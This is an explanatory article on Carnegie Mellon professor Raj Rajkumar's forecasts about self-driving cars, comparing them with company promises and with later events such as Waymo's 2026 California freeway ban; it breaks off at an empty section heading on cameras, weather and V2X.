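# Raj Rajkumar's skepticism about robotaxi timelines

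## Who Raj Rajkumar is and what he means by a self-driving car

Ragunathan "Raj" Rajkumar is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who has helped build self-driving cars since the 2000s. For about a decade he has told reporters and legislators that these cars will take longer to arrive than their makers promise. Some of those makers now sell rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, so whether he was right depends a good deal on which kind of car he meant at the time.

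### Career and interests

Rajkumar's authority comes first from the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. He led the systems engineering group of Tartan Racing, the Carnegie Mellon team that won. The vehicles had to drive 60 miles among moving traffic at speeds up to 30 miles per hour. According to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009), each vehicle had to obey traffic rules, negotiate intersections, merge, park, and handle abnormal events unaided. One unsafe or illegal maneuver could eliminate a team. Of the 89 teams that registered, 11 qualified for the final, and six finished by DARPA's count. Officials reviewed each team's traffic infractions and time overnight before naming a winner.

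The winning car, a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, carried 17 sensors. The main one was a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Software merged the readings into a model of the road, the fixed obstacles and the other vehicles. It then predicted where those vehicles would be over the next few seconds and picked a path that avoided them. A separate recovery system took over when the normal planner found no usable path, such as when something blocked the lane. The car's systems worked, though at neighborhood speeds and in a mock town. The course was inside a training facility in Victorville, California, according to NREC's *Urban Challenge*, a page from the Carnegie Mellon robotics center that helped build the car.

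In 2013 Rajkumar founded Ottomatika to sell self-driving software developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The parts supplier Delphi used the software in an Audi that drove across the United States, and it bought Ottomatika in 2015. Rajkumar also co-directed a research team that the university ran with General Motors, which later owned the robotaxi company Cruise. In 2013 the team's self-driving Cadillac took the chairman of the House transportation committee 33 miles from the Pittsburgh suburbs to the airport. According to the university, no human intervened during the drive.

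Raj Rajkumar's faculty profile at Carnegie Mellon University lists him as director of Mobility21, a research center of the US Department of Transportation, and of Safety21, a road safety initiative that received $20 million in federal funds.

Rajkumar has sold a self-driving company and worked for years with a carmaker that owned another, and neither gave him an obvious reason to talk the technology down. The research centers did give him a reason, because unsolved problems justify grants. It makes sense to check his forecasts against events rather than take them on authority.

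### Levels, and the limits on them

"Self-driving car" has no fixed meaning in ordinary speech, so engineers use a scale from SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), revises a standard from 2014.

A Level 1 car has either lane centering or a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and a Level 2 car has both, as Ziegler (2023) explained in the *Wall Street Journal* article *When Will Cars Be Fully Self-Driving?* The human is still the driver at both levels. SAE now calls these features driver-support systems and reserves the term "automated-driving systems" for Levels 3 to 5. Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) attributed the change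 to widespread confusion between the two kinds of system. At Level 3 the car drives, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, but the car drives itself only in set places and conditions. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions.

Suppose snow starts to fall halfway through the 33-mile drive to the Pittsburgh airport. In a Level 2 car, the commuter has been watching the road all along and is still the driver, perhaps without lane centering because the snow has hidden the lane markings. In a Level 4 car, which its makers have cleared for those suburbs and that highway only in fair weather, the passenger may be asleep. When the snow exceeds the car's limits, it has to reach a safe stop without waking anybody, and the passenger may miss the flight. A careful operator would have checked the forecast and declined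 the booking. A Level 5 car keeps going for as long as a skilled human would, and it would do the same on a farm road in another state.

A Level 4 car is limited to its operating domain, meaning the roads, area, weather and speeds in which its makers designed it to drive. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, gives geography, traffic, speed and roadways as examples. The domain can be very small. A shuttle that loops one office park and a taxi that covers a whole metropolitan area in any weather short of a blizzard are both Level 4. The claim that "Level 4 has arrived" can therefore be true many years before most people can hail a Level 4 car. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* also points out that a level describes a feature rather than the car itself, and that the feature may not always be switched on or available.

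A car that appears to drive itself may also rely on people. The Cadillac on its way to the airport had a safety driver, a person in the car who can take over from the automated system. The university reported that the safety driver rarely had to take over and that the car had never had a collision. That was a good record for a prototype, but removing the safety driver is much harder, because even rare takeovers are then too many. A company can still provide remote assistance to a driverless car, with staff elsewhere who advise it when its software cannot decide what to do, for example by confirming that it may pass a stalled truck. The car still steers itself and can still count as Level 4. Such arrangements had become common enough by 2021 that SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) announced new terms for remote support.

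Two statements from early 2023 can both be true because they refer to different levels of automation, though they can seem contradictory when a headline omits the level. In February Farrah (2023), testifying to the House for an industry association whose members included Cruise and its rival Waymo, said that autonomous vehicles "are here now". He pointed to ride-hailing, trucking, delivery and shuttle services in several states, all of which run inside an operating domain. In April Ziegler of the *Wall Street Journal* asked Rajkumar whether cars would ever reach Level 5, which means driving without such a domain. Rajkumar answered that this might never be possible, or was "at least many years or decades away", and added that "more limited but very useful solutions" would come sooner.

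### The 2021 House testimony

Rajkumar set out his position at length on May 18, 2021, before a House subcommittee on consumer protection and commerce. In the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Promises and Perils* (2022), he supported the technology. He cited the 42,000 people who die on American roads each year and said a car that needs no driver would give blind, disabled and elderly people independence. He also said the Urban Challenge had demonstrated that such a car was feasible in practice.

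Representative Mike Doyle recalled the "luminaries--or charlatans" of Silicon Valley who had said a few years earlier that drivers would soon be obsolete. Rajkumar agreed that there had been a cycle of hype, and said a trough of disillusionment had followed. He said a machine that people could trust to drive at any time was always going to take a long while to mature, because driving is the most complex activity adults regularly engage in, and a driver who shuts both eyes for a couple of seconds on a highway can end up dead. He wanted Congress to get past the disillusionment too, and to put on "the reality goggles".

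Rajkumar said every system on the market was Level 2, and he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to teach the public about the "deep chasm" between driver assistance and full autonomy. He also said at least one carmaker was misdescribing its product. He did not name it, but the Eno Center for Transportation, in *Congressional Hearing Discusses Promises and Perils of Automated Vehicles*, took him to mean Tesla. He thought buyers who believed such claims might die or endanger others, and people who saw through them would lose trust in the whole industry. He expected Level 5 to be at least five years away, "if not much longer".

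Rajkumar's own wording was sometimes easy to misread. When Representative John Joyce asked him about Level 5, he replied that there were "no fully autonomous vehicles on the entire planet, period". Earlier in the same hearing, he had described a two-hour video of a car driving through a Chinese city in light Sunday-morning traffic with nobody inside. The two remarks are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means Level 5, which is what Joyce had asked about. Anyone who read the quotation alone would conclude that no car anywhere drove without a human.

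Rajkumar argued that a robotaxi company that keeps an attendant in the car would do better to buy a normal car and hire a driver, because it pays for the attendant and for costly sensors and computers but collects the same fare as an ordinary taxi. Robotaxis would therefore have to reach "level 4-plus" to sustain a business, which might take some time, and he called their near-term viability unclear. He expected privately owned cars to gain most in the near term, because the owner is already on board and can help the car through difficulties at no extra cost. None of this implies that robotaxis would need Level 5, and the distinction matters for judging him later.

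He also wanted regulation to vary by use and operating domain. He told Representative Anna Eshoo that the rules for a private car with a licensed driver inside could be broader than those for a taxi with no human operator. For heavy trucks, regulators could permit automated driving only on highways, where there are no pedestrians, and only in good weather. He wanted a single national framework instead of fifty state ones, with officials revisiting it about once a year because the technology would outpace any fixed rules.

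The rest of his program called for spending on basic research into how to verify that an automated car is safe, and on 5G networks and V2X, radio links between a vehicle and traffic signals, road signs, other vehicles and pedestrians. He also asked for more federal grants to try the technology on real roads and collect data, a larger budget and more technical staff for NHTSA, and retraining for workers whose jobs might change.

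Rajkumar saw competition from China as a reason for urgency. He said that Chinese companies, helped by relatively lax regulation, were "now surging ahead", and that the United States could lose "the whole enchilada" in a market he put at about $7 trillion a year. The other two witnesses were not persuaded. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought the United States was leading, and Greg Regan, who spoke for the transport unions, said it depended on what one meant by "lead". Rajkumar's evidence was uneven. He cited annual Chinese competitions in which the cars had visibly improved, China's strength in making electric vehicles, and the two-hour video. He also cited an announcement by the Chinese company Baidu that it would have more than 2,000 autonomous vehicles in several cities within a couple of years, which is odd because he distrusts company schedules.

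Some of what he recommended would pay for work like his own. He wanted Congress to expand the Transportation Department's Automated Driving System Demonstration Grants, and Carnegie Mellon was already a partner in one. Pennsylvania's transportation department (PennDOT) named the university as part of its core team in its application for that grant, *Safe Integration of Automated Vehicles into Work Zones*. It planned to send the university's self-driving car through road works, where it said automated vehicles "do not perform well", and to test V2X radios there. The grant was $8,409,444, according to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*. In January 2025, Rajkumar demonstrated research on the same problem to Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary.

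This shows no sign of bad faith. People who spend their careers on a problem usually think it deserves more money, and Rajkumar was open about his federal sponsor. Seventeen days after the House hearing, Rajkumar (2021) began his testimony to a Pennsylvania Senate committee, *Written Testimony of Dr. Raj Rajkumar*, by saying that he directed a center sponsored by the US Department of Transportation.

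## What he predicted and what the companies promised

In 2013, Rajkumar expected self-driving cars to go on sale around 2020, and the head of Google's project named the same year in 2015. Rajkumar became clearly more cautious than the companies only around 2015, and by 2023 he doubted that a Level 5 car would ever exist.

### Before 2015

His earliest known forecast dates from March 2011, when he co-directed the General Motors lab at Carnegie Mellon. He told The Washington Times (2011) that by 2015 there would be at least an engineering prototype that deserved to be called completely autonomous, and that it should be possible to sell one in "about 10 years roughly". He gave no level because SAE had not yet published its scale of driving automation, but a completely autonomous car that anyone could buy would be Level 5 or close to it.

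In August 2013 Brian Naylor of NPR, the US public radio network, rode in the lab's Cadillac on a busy suburban highway with Rajkumar and an engineer, who sat behind the wheel. The car tended to brake at the last minute and floor the accelerator, and it had trouble changing lanes when another car was in the way, according to the transcript in WFDD's *Hitting road without driver*. Rajkumar nevertheless predicted that the technology for driverless cars on normal roads would be ready by 2020 (Naylor, 2013). He thought the law and insurance companies might need a bit longer.

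About two weeks later the same car made its trip to the Pittsburgh airport. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the trip, *Carnegie Mellon Creates Practical Self-Driving Car* (2013), Rajkumar called the car "the holy grail of autonomous driving because it can do it all". He suggested that self-driving vehicles would begin to be commercially available around 2020. The praise may reflect the promotional purpose of a university press release, but the date matches what he had told Naylor.

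He was more guarded in front of Congress that November. He advised that a human must stay in the driver's seat "for the foreseeable future", even in a vehicle capable of driving itself, according to the hearing transcript, *How Autonomous Vehicles Will Shape the Future of Surface Transportation* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2014). He also said the driverless car was "not a question of if, but when", and he hoped the technology would reduce highway spending between 2030 and 2040. The Verge Today's *Self driving vehicles still a decade away experts tell congress* (2013), citing the Detroit News, reported that he expected an autonomous vehicle "sometime in the 2020s". A General Motors vice president on the same panel also thought that cars needing no human oversight were a long way off. The press release and the testimony do not strictly contradict each other, since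 a carmaker could sell a car with a self-driving mode in 2020 and still require a licensed adult behind the wheel, but that car would be much more limited than one that "can do it all".

In August 2014, Rajkumar told the *Washington Post* that the totally driverless version "will happen in the 2020s", as quoted by Rajan in *The American Bazaar*. The Post had just watched the Cadillac drive around Washington, where it stopped behind a parked service truck and a human had to steer it past. Within three to five years, Rajkumar expected a "highway pilot" that would let the owner put the car in the right lane and tell it to go to San Francisco. He said he had "absolutely no doubt at all" that such cars were coming, and that he welcomed skepticism from people who doubted it.

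In November 2014, Carnegie Mellon celebrated thirty years of self-driving research, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's College of Engineering Marks 30th Birthday of Self-driving Car Technology*. The Pittsburgh radio station WESA interviewed Rajkumar about it. According to WESA's *CMU Celebrates 30 Years of the Self-Driving Car*, he thought fully autonomous vehicles would not be available for another 30 to 40 years, which would mean 2044 at the earliest. This was the station's paraphrase, and in the same interview he said "we are very optimistic" and spoke of being almost at an inflection point. He may have had something like Level 5 in mind, or the reporter may have misunderstood him. Although the WESA figure looks the most prescient now, it deserves little weight because he had predicted the 2020s three months earlier and did so again eight months later.

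### From 2015 to 2018

In a February 2015 interview with the bank Goldman Sachs, Rajkumar predicted what carmakers would sell over the next three to five years. Business Insider India's *Self-driving cars could be common by the 2020s* (2015) lists cars that steer and brake in their own lane on the highway, pass slower vehicles, park themselves and crawl through traffic jams. Nearly all of this is driver assistance. He expected people to stay in the driver's seat for the foreseeable future, with complete autonomy coming "eventually". The article's headline is much bolder than his reported statements.

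His best-known forecast came in a July 2015 Associated Press interview, which Wheels24 ran as *6 questions for autonomous car expert*. Asked how long it would be until autonomous cars were in private hands, Rajkumar said full automation would happen "sometime in the mid- to late-2020's". Until then, he said, cars would drive themselves on highways, in traffic jams and in some city areas where the traffic lights could communicate with them. The interviewer also asked whether Google could have a fully automated car ready in five years, as the company said it would. Rajkumar replied that it was feasible for prototypes and demonstrations, but "taking the driver out of the equation is, I think, very different".

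It is unclear which level of automation he meant. Two years later he defined full automation as Level 5, and a private buyer would expect a car to work wherever the owner drove. But he also told the AP that he expected U.S. adoption "under more limited conditions", with California, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Nevada leading, which sounds like Level 4. He called the remaining technical problems "solvable".

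That September, The Star's *Automakers, Google take different roads to automated cars* (2015) contrasted Rajkumar's views with those of Chris Urmson, who had come to Google from Carnegie Mellon. Rajkumar expected self-driving cars to evolve step by step, with humans in charge for a long time. Urmson thought a car that needed no human input was safer and could be ready for production by 2020.

The next summer, Voice of America broadcast Putic's report *Strides Made in Self-driving Cars, But Much Work Remains*, whose summary joked that the cars were just around the corner but nobody knew how far away the corner was. In the report, Rajkumar said that a vehicle able to drive itself everywhere, which plainly means Level 5, would take "about 10 years, maybe more than 10 years", meaning June 2026 or later. In September 2016 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the technology just isn't there"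 and that there was a long way to go before anyone could take the driver out of the driver's seat. This second statement gives no date and also covers Level 4.

Rajkumar (2021) reused both quotations in a June keynote talk, *Autonomous Vehicles*, on a slide headed "Not Everyone Bought Into The Hype". Beneath them he added a 2017 remark by another researcher, Steven Shladover, who said he would not be surprised to wait until 2075. Rajkumar's own forecast of ten years looks rather optimistic by comparison. The slide starts in 2016 and leaves out his forecasts from 2011 and 2013, which would have undermined its point.

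Rajkumar (2017) defined full automation most clearly in *Highly Automated Vehicles (HAV) Testing Legislation*, his March 2017 testimony to the Pennsylvania legislature. He listed the SAE levels, equated "full automation" with Level 5, and said there was "quite some distance" left to reach it. He said some of the benefits were many years away, though he expected automation to make crashes less severe "sooner than many of us think". He gave no year. He was asking the legislators not to hold the technology back, so he had a reason to mention both its promise and its difficulty.

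A profile in The Hindu the same year put driverless consumer vehicles only "a few years" off, though that could equally be the reporter's opinion or Rajkumar's. Rajkumar himself said that the technology was imperfect and that nobody should over-market it. He was worried about hype from Uber, Google and Tesla.

In 2018 Rajkumar told journalists on a training program to "beware the hype" and warned that the road to full automation had many "speed bumps and potholes", according to the National Press Foundation's *Autonomous Vehicles Are Coming* (2018). In the same talk he repeated his line from 2013 that self-driving cars were a question of when, not if, and described how society might look in 2040.

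### 2021 and 2023

By May 2021, when Rajkumar testified to the House that Level 5 was "at least five years" away, he had stopped giving a latest date. In an April 2023 interview, he told Ziegler that Level 5, where a car might lack even a steering wheel, might never come. He called it "beyond the means of technology that exists today" or that would exist in the foreseeable future.

By then, others were skeptical too. Juergen Reers of the consulting firm Accenture told Ziegler that Level 5 would require human-level artificial intelligence, and that there was no accepted theory of how to build it. Alexandre Bayen, an engineer at Berkeley, was not sure that full automation everywhere was even the goal.

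In 2023 Rajkumar also took part in a public debate with Brad Templeton, a futurist who had advised Google's self-driving team, a lidar company and a maker of delivery robots. Templeton argued that autonomous vehicles would be mainstream within ten years and Rajkumar argued that they would not, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Raj Rajkumar Debate*. The organizer, Mobility Impact Partners, uses an Oxford-style format, in which each speaker defends one side of a motion. A position argued in that format is weaker evidence of what a speaker privately expects than an answer to a reporter's open question. The motion is also vague, because "mainstream" has no agreed threshold and doesn't specify a level of automation. Robotaxis could be running in dozens of cities in 2033 and the two men could still disagree about who had won.

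Timothy Lee, a journalist trained in computer science, made a detailed case for optimism the same year in *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, published in Understanding AI. Lee granted that the 2016 forecasts had failed and that several projects had closed. But Waymo and Cruise were already selling driverless rides, so they knew far better than in 2018 what the job required. Their cars were also improving. Regular passengers found that Waymo's newer vehicles drove more smoothly and confidently, and Cruise had driven its second million driverless miles in three months. The widely reported mistakes, such as driving over fire hoses or through caution tape, had mostly been frustrating but not very dangerous, and engineers could learn from them. Lee thought making money would be harder, because the companies avoided freeways and, until recently, the downtowns and airports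 where taxi riders most want to go.

Lee himself raised the best objection to this. In 2018 he reported that Waymo was ordering 62,000 minivans, apparently for a large launch, but five years later its commercial fleet was still in the hundreds. He thought he might be disappointed again.

Lee was defending Level 4, and Rajkumar also expected limited services, but they could have disagreed about the timeline. The optimists' position on timing has since come to look stronger. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company would pass a million paid rides a week in the United States by the end of the year.

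No dated forecast by Rajkumar from after 2023 has been found, although Waymo has since come to his own city, Pittsburgh. It announced the expansion in December 2025, and by March 2026 it had permission to test its cars there in autonomous mode with a specialist at the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo expands robotaxi push in Pittsburgh* (2026). Local reporters asked other people for comment. Troy (2025), in *Driverless cab service Waymo coming to Pittsburgh*, quoted a technology council and a transit campaigner, and the *Post-Gazette* article reprinted as Mass Transit's *Waymo, meet Pittsburgh* (2026) quoted a professor from Philadelphia.

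### How far his horizon moved

In 2011 Rajkumar thought a self-driving car would go on sale in about ten years. In 2016 he thought a car that could drive everywhere was about ten years away, or more. His estimate had therefore moved from around 2021 to around 2026 or later.

After that, the earliest date he would accept hardly moved. It was the mid-2020s in 2015, about 2026 in 2016, and 2026 again in 2021. But he stopped setting a latest date. In 2015 his range ended with the 2020s, in 2016 he added "maybe more", in 2021 "much longer", and in 2023 he allowed that it might never happen. He seems mostly to have grown less certain, rather than settled on a new year.

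Rajkumar's predictions changed partly because the question did. Driving on "normal roads", the target in 2013, is easier than driving "everywhere", the target in 2016, and a Level 5 car without a steering wheel is at least as hard as that. But he also changed his mind. In 2015 he called the obstacles to full automation solvable, and eight years later he doubted that anyone would ever overcome them.

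Press quotations do not allow much more precision than this. Rajkumar gave no probabilities, so "mid- to late-2020's" could mean even odds or near certainty. "At least five years, if not much longer" can turn out wrong only if the car arrives early. Editors also trimmed what he said. The AP interview was "edited for length and clarity", and Ziegler published excerpts. Wheels24 added a photo caption to the AP interview claiming that Rajkumar thought self-driving cars could be common by 2025. He said nothing of the kind in the interview, where 2025 was roughly the earliest date for full automation to happen at all.

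### The companies' deadlines

The companies made more specific promises, usually about cars with no driver and often about cars with no steering wheel. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) collects several of them, and Quartz's *It took Elon Musk 12 long years to deliver on his promise* follows up on Tesla's. Any promise below that is not in quotation marks is a journalist's paraphrase.

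| Company | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (2015) | A fully automated car that "could be ready for production" (The Star) | 2020 | No car went on sale. Its successor Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in October 2020 (Rinehart) |
| Ford (2016) | Start selling cars without steering wheels (Understanding AI) | 2021 | Missed. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
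| Lyft (2016) | Most rides in fully autonomous vehicles "within five years" (Rinehart) | 2021 | Missed. Lyft gave up its own project in 2021 |
| General Motors | Mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals (Rinehart) | 2019 | Missed |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors (2018) | Launch a commercial driverless service (Understanding AI) | 2019 | Missed. Cruise began driverless operation in 2021 and charged for rides from 2022 |
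| Tesla (Elon Musk, 2019) | "A million robotaxis on the road" (Quartz) | 2020 | Missed. Perhaps a dozen were running in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors on board |

Google came closest, though whether it succeeded depends on which level of automation is meant. By the end of 2020, paying passengers could ride with nobody at the wheel in a small part of the Phoenix area, but Google had not produced a car that could go anywhere. Urmson's claim had also been milder than people remembered. The Star reported him saying that such a car "could" be ready, while the AP's interviewer told Rajkumar that Google "will" have one.

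Accounts of Lyft's promise also differ. Rinehart and Lee both describe it as covering the majority of rides. On his 2021 slide, Rajkumar dated it 2017, applied it to most Lyft vehicles, and included a further claim that car ownership would disappear by 2025. He had good reason to complain about hype, but he did not record the companies' promises carefully.

His forecasts from 2015 onward were roughly five to ten years later than these deadlines. The gap matters to anyone deciding whether to invest, though it is smaller than his later reputation as a skeptic suggests. The comparison is also a little unfair to the companies, because a Lyft ride across town needs only Level 4, while Rajkumar's ten-year forecast in 2016 was for a car that drives everywhere. His remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that September directly contradicted Ford and Lyft but did not include a date.

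Musk is the extreme case. In 2013 he predicted self-driving Teslas by 2016, according to Rinehart, and in 2019 he said a car without a steering wheel or pedals was "probably two years" off. Like Rajkumar, Musk kept pushing his dates back, but Musk's new dates were still near. In June 2025, when Tesla had about a dozen robotaxis in Austin, he promised "millions" of fully autonomous Teslas by late 2026.

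## His engineering reasons and how they have held up

Rajkumar doubted such deadlines mainly because roads produce more odd situations than anyone can prepare a computer for. He gave his reasons most fully to Ziegler in 2023, and some of them go back to his 2015 interview with the AP. They apply most strongly to a Level 5 car, because a Level 4 robotaxi can stop, ask a human for help or stay off a difficult road. Waymo relies on all of these fallbacks, and some of them failed in public in 2025 and 2026.

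### Gaps in the training data

A neural network learns to recognize objects from examples. Rajkumar said that if a camera picks up an obstacle that was missing from those examples, the network may or may not detect it. Philip Koopman, a safety specialist from Rajkumar's department at Carnegie Mellon, reports in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that his team found an early perception system had trouble seeing people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently nobody had trained it in the rain or around road works.

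Although more pictures of raincoats would presumably fix that gap, Rajkumar argues that there will always be another, because the road has an "infinite number of known and unknown scenarios and obstacles". The other two members of the Ziegler panel partly agreed. Reers said that neural networks need millions of examples, whereas humans learn from a few. Bayen asked whether anyone would let a car drive in rural France if it had trained on enough dogs and cats but too few sheep and cows. But he was more hopeful than Rajkumar because researchers were working on transfer learning, which applies what a system has learned in one setting to another.

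Rajkumar's remedy was to fit several kinds of sensor. A lidar or radar can detect a solid object in the road without identifying it, so the car can slow down or stop whether the object is a child, a kangaroo or a pedestrian in a funny costume. He thought some companies relied on cameras alone because smartphones had made cameras cheap, and that camera-only vision would fall short of human eyes and brains "for a long time to come".

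This works only if stopping is usually the right response. A car that brakes for every plastic bag risks being hit from behind, and when Rajkumar spoke, federal authorities were investigating reports that Cruise's taxis had caused several rear-end crashes. He accepted some of this risk, saying that software could not reliably read a pedestrian's intentions, so the cars would have to be cautious for the foreseeable future.

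He also called it a "red herring" to treat driving entirely as an AI problem. Engineers had built airliners, rail networks, nuclear power plants and spacecraft with various degrees of autonomy and without AI, and he saw AI as one tool among many. The comparison is only partly convincing, because trains have their own tracks and airliners have air traffic control, and neither shares its path with cyclists. These industries show the value of backup systems, but they are weak evidence of how much of driving can be automated without machine learning.

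### Rare situations in a large fleet

Rare situations are a bigger problem for a robotaxi company than for a motorist. Suppose a mattress slides off a truck in front of a car once per million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter this about once in 77 years, which is longer than most people drive.

Waymo was serving more than half a million trips a week in November 2026, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). If each trip takes eight miles, a guess that includes the empty drive to the passenger, the fleet covers 4 million miles a week and would encounter the mattress about four times. The California State Assembly gives a firmer figure of 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo in the state from 2023 onward, enough for about 60 such encounters.

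Engineers could deal with one such hazard, but the long tail is a problem because it contains so many. If there are a thousand different hazards, each as rare as the mattress, a car meets one of them every thousand miles. The motorist meets 13 a year and usually copes. The fleet meets 4,000 a week, including about four of each kind, so the engineers soon have plenty of examples to learn from.

If each hazard were a hundred times rarer but there were a hundred times as many, a car would still meet one every thousand miles, so the ride would be no safer. But the whole fleet would meet any particular hazard only about twice a year, and developers would have 100,000 of them to fix. Collecting more data works well with a thousand hazards but badly with 100,000 rarer ones. Much of the disagreement between Rajkumar and the optimists is about which case real roads resemble, and nobody has a complete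 list of hazards to count. Koopman suspects that there may be too many rare hazards for developers ever to catch enough of them.

Incidents can become more frequent even as the cars improve, if mileage grows faster than the error rate per mile falls. A fleet that doubles its mileage and halves its error rate will have about as many incidents as before.

### Stopping and asking for help

Companies running a Level 4 service don't have to foresee everything if their cars can recognize trouble, stop somewhere safe and call remote assistance. Koopman regards this approach as the industry's tacit admission that it cannot train cars to handle the long tail of rare situations. He doesn't object to the approach if companies run it safely, and he thinks robotaxis are not viable for general use without it.

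Remote assistance can fail in several ways. The car may not detect that it needs help, since machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant may not understand the scene, for example whether a person on the ground tripped or was struck by the car. Understanding it may take tens of seconds while traffic keeps moving, and the assistant may still lack the controls to solve the problem. The assistant may also give a wrong answer when prompted, for example about whether a light is red, and the car has no good way of detecting the error.

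Rajkumar's 2021 objection to the cost of robotaxis with a paid attendant would apply equally to a robotaxi that needed its own full-time remote assistant. Sharing one assistant among many cars saves money, as long as the cars do not all need help at once.

On December 20, 2025, a widespread power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled at various intersections and held up traffic, according to *California in talks with autonomous vehicle operators over emergency response plans* (2025). The article does not give the number of stalled cars. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars that each need one minute of help every ten hours, fewer than two calls are in progress at a typical moment. If all 1,000 need help within the same ten minutes of a blackout, the company needs about 100 assistants. Koopman says companies should staff for surges caused by power cuts,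 hurricanes and earthquakes.

The blackout exposed a weakness in both Rajkumar's remedy and Waymo's system. Slowing or stopping is a sensible response to a strange object, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection becomes an obstacle itself. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, responded by announcing standards for remote assistants. In 2026 it approved wider rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and allow local officials to electronically order the cars out of an emergency zone, as California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reported. Police can also ticket the companies. NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026) linked these changes to a string of incidents in which robotaxis stalled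 at busy intersections or obstructed emergency vehicles.

Waymo's cars drew complaints in numerous states for illegally passing school buses, according to The Truth About Cars' *California to Start Ticketing Driverless Cars*, which gives no count. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried without success to help train the cars to stop for its buses. He suspects the fault lies in end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor readings to steering. This approach makes sophisticated behavior easier to get, but it may also make unwanted behavior hard to remove. If Koopman is right, Rajkumar's warning against treating driving as purely an AI problem has held up better than his comparison with nuclear power plants.

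School buses are large, yellow and common, so the failures involving them are better described as a failure to learn a well-known rule than as examples of the long tail. Koopman avoids this objection by counting as an edge case anything that the training data underrepresents, however ordinary it is. By his definition, every mistake by a car in working order is an edge case. The definition is useful to engineers because it stops them from excusing failures as freak events, but it also means that no accident could count as evidence against the long-tail theory.

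### Construction zones and California's freeway order

Waymo's clearest setback came on freeways, where it had begun carrying passengers in 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had passed signs saying the ramps were closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles through a software update, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reported. Its filing with NHTSA described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

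The cars returned to freeways in late July with new software. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to make it slow down.

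The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department said this happened despite restrictions and corrections that followed similar incidents on May 18. Before the DMV lifts the order, Waymo must show that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain.

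Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the order did not require that. About a week later it issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Hale (2026) reported on November 28, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, that the closed-lane recall followed 11 entries into such lanes. Waymo still had no final fix then, and its cars were still off the freeways. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

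Eleven entries are very few beside half a million trips a week, and The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays the company's statement that none of the reported closed-lane incidents involved a collision. This is limited reassurance, because even if one entry in five led to a collision, a run of 11 without any would happen about one time in twelve. Road workers on foot, who had not chosen to ride in a robotaxi, were also at risk. Rajkumar complained in 2023 that the public expects perfection from computers and that a single crash by an automated car gets outsize attention. The DMV acted without any crash, but it had already allowed one round of corrections, and the problem had come back.

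Extra sensors might not have helped. A closed lane is often an empty stretch of good road, so lidar would correctly detect nothing in the way. The car has to interpret the cones and signs. Rajkumar came closer to describing this problem in 2015, when Wheels24 quoted him on how people use "societal cues", such as following the tire marks of earlier cars when they cannot see the lane markings. He said this kind of intelligence would take longer.

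The withdrawal also shows why the long tail is a bigger problem for Level 5 than for Level 4. Waymo removed freeways from its operating domain and kept carrying passengers on surface streets, though some trips took longer. Level 5 does not allow a restricted operating domain, so a car that cannot handle freeway construction is not Level 5.

### Cameras, weather and V2X

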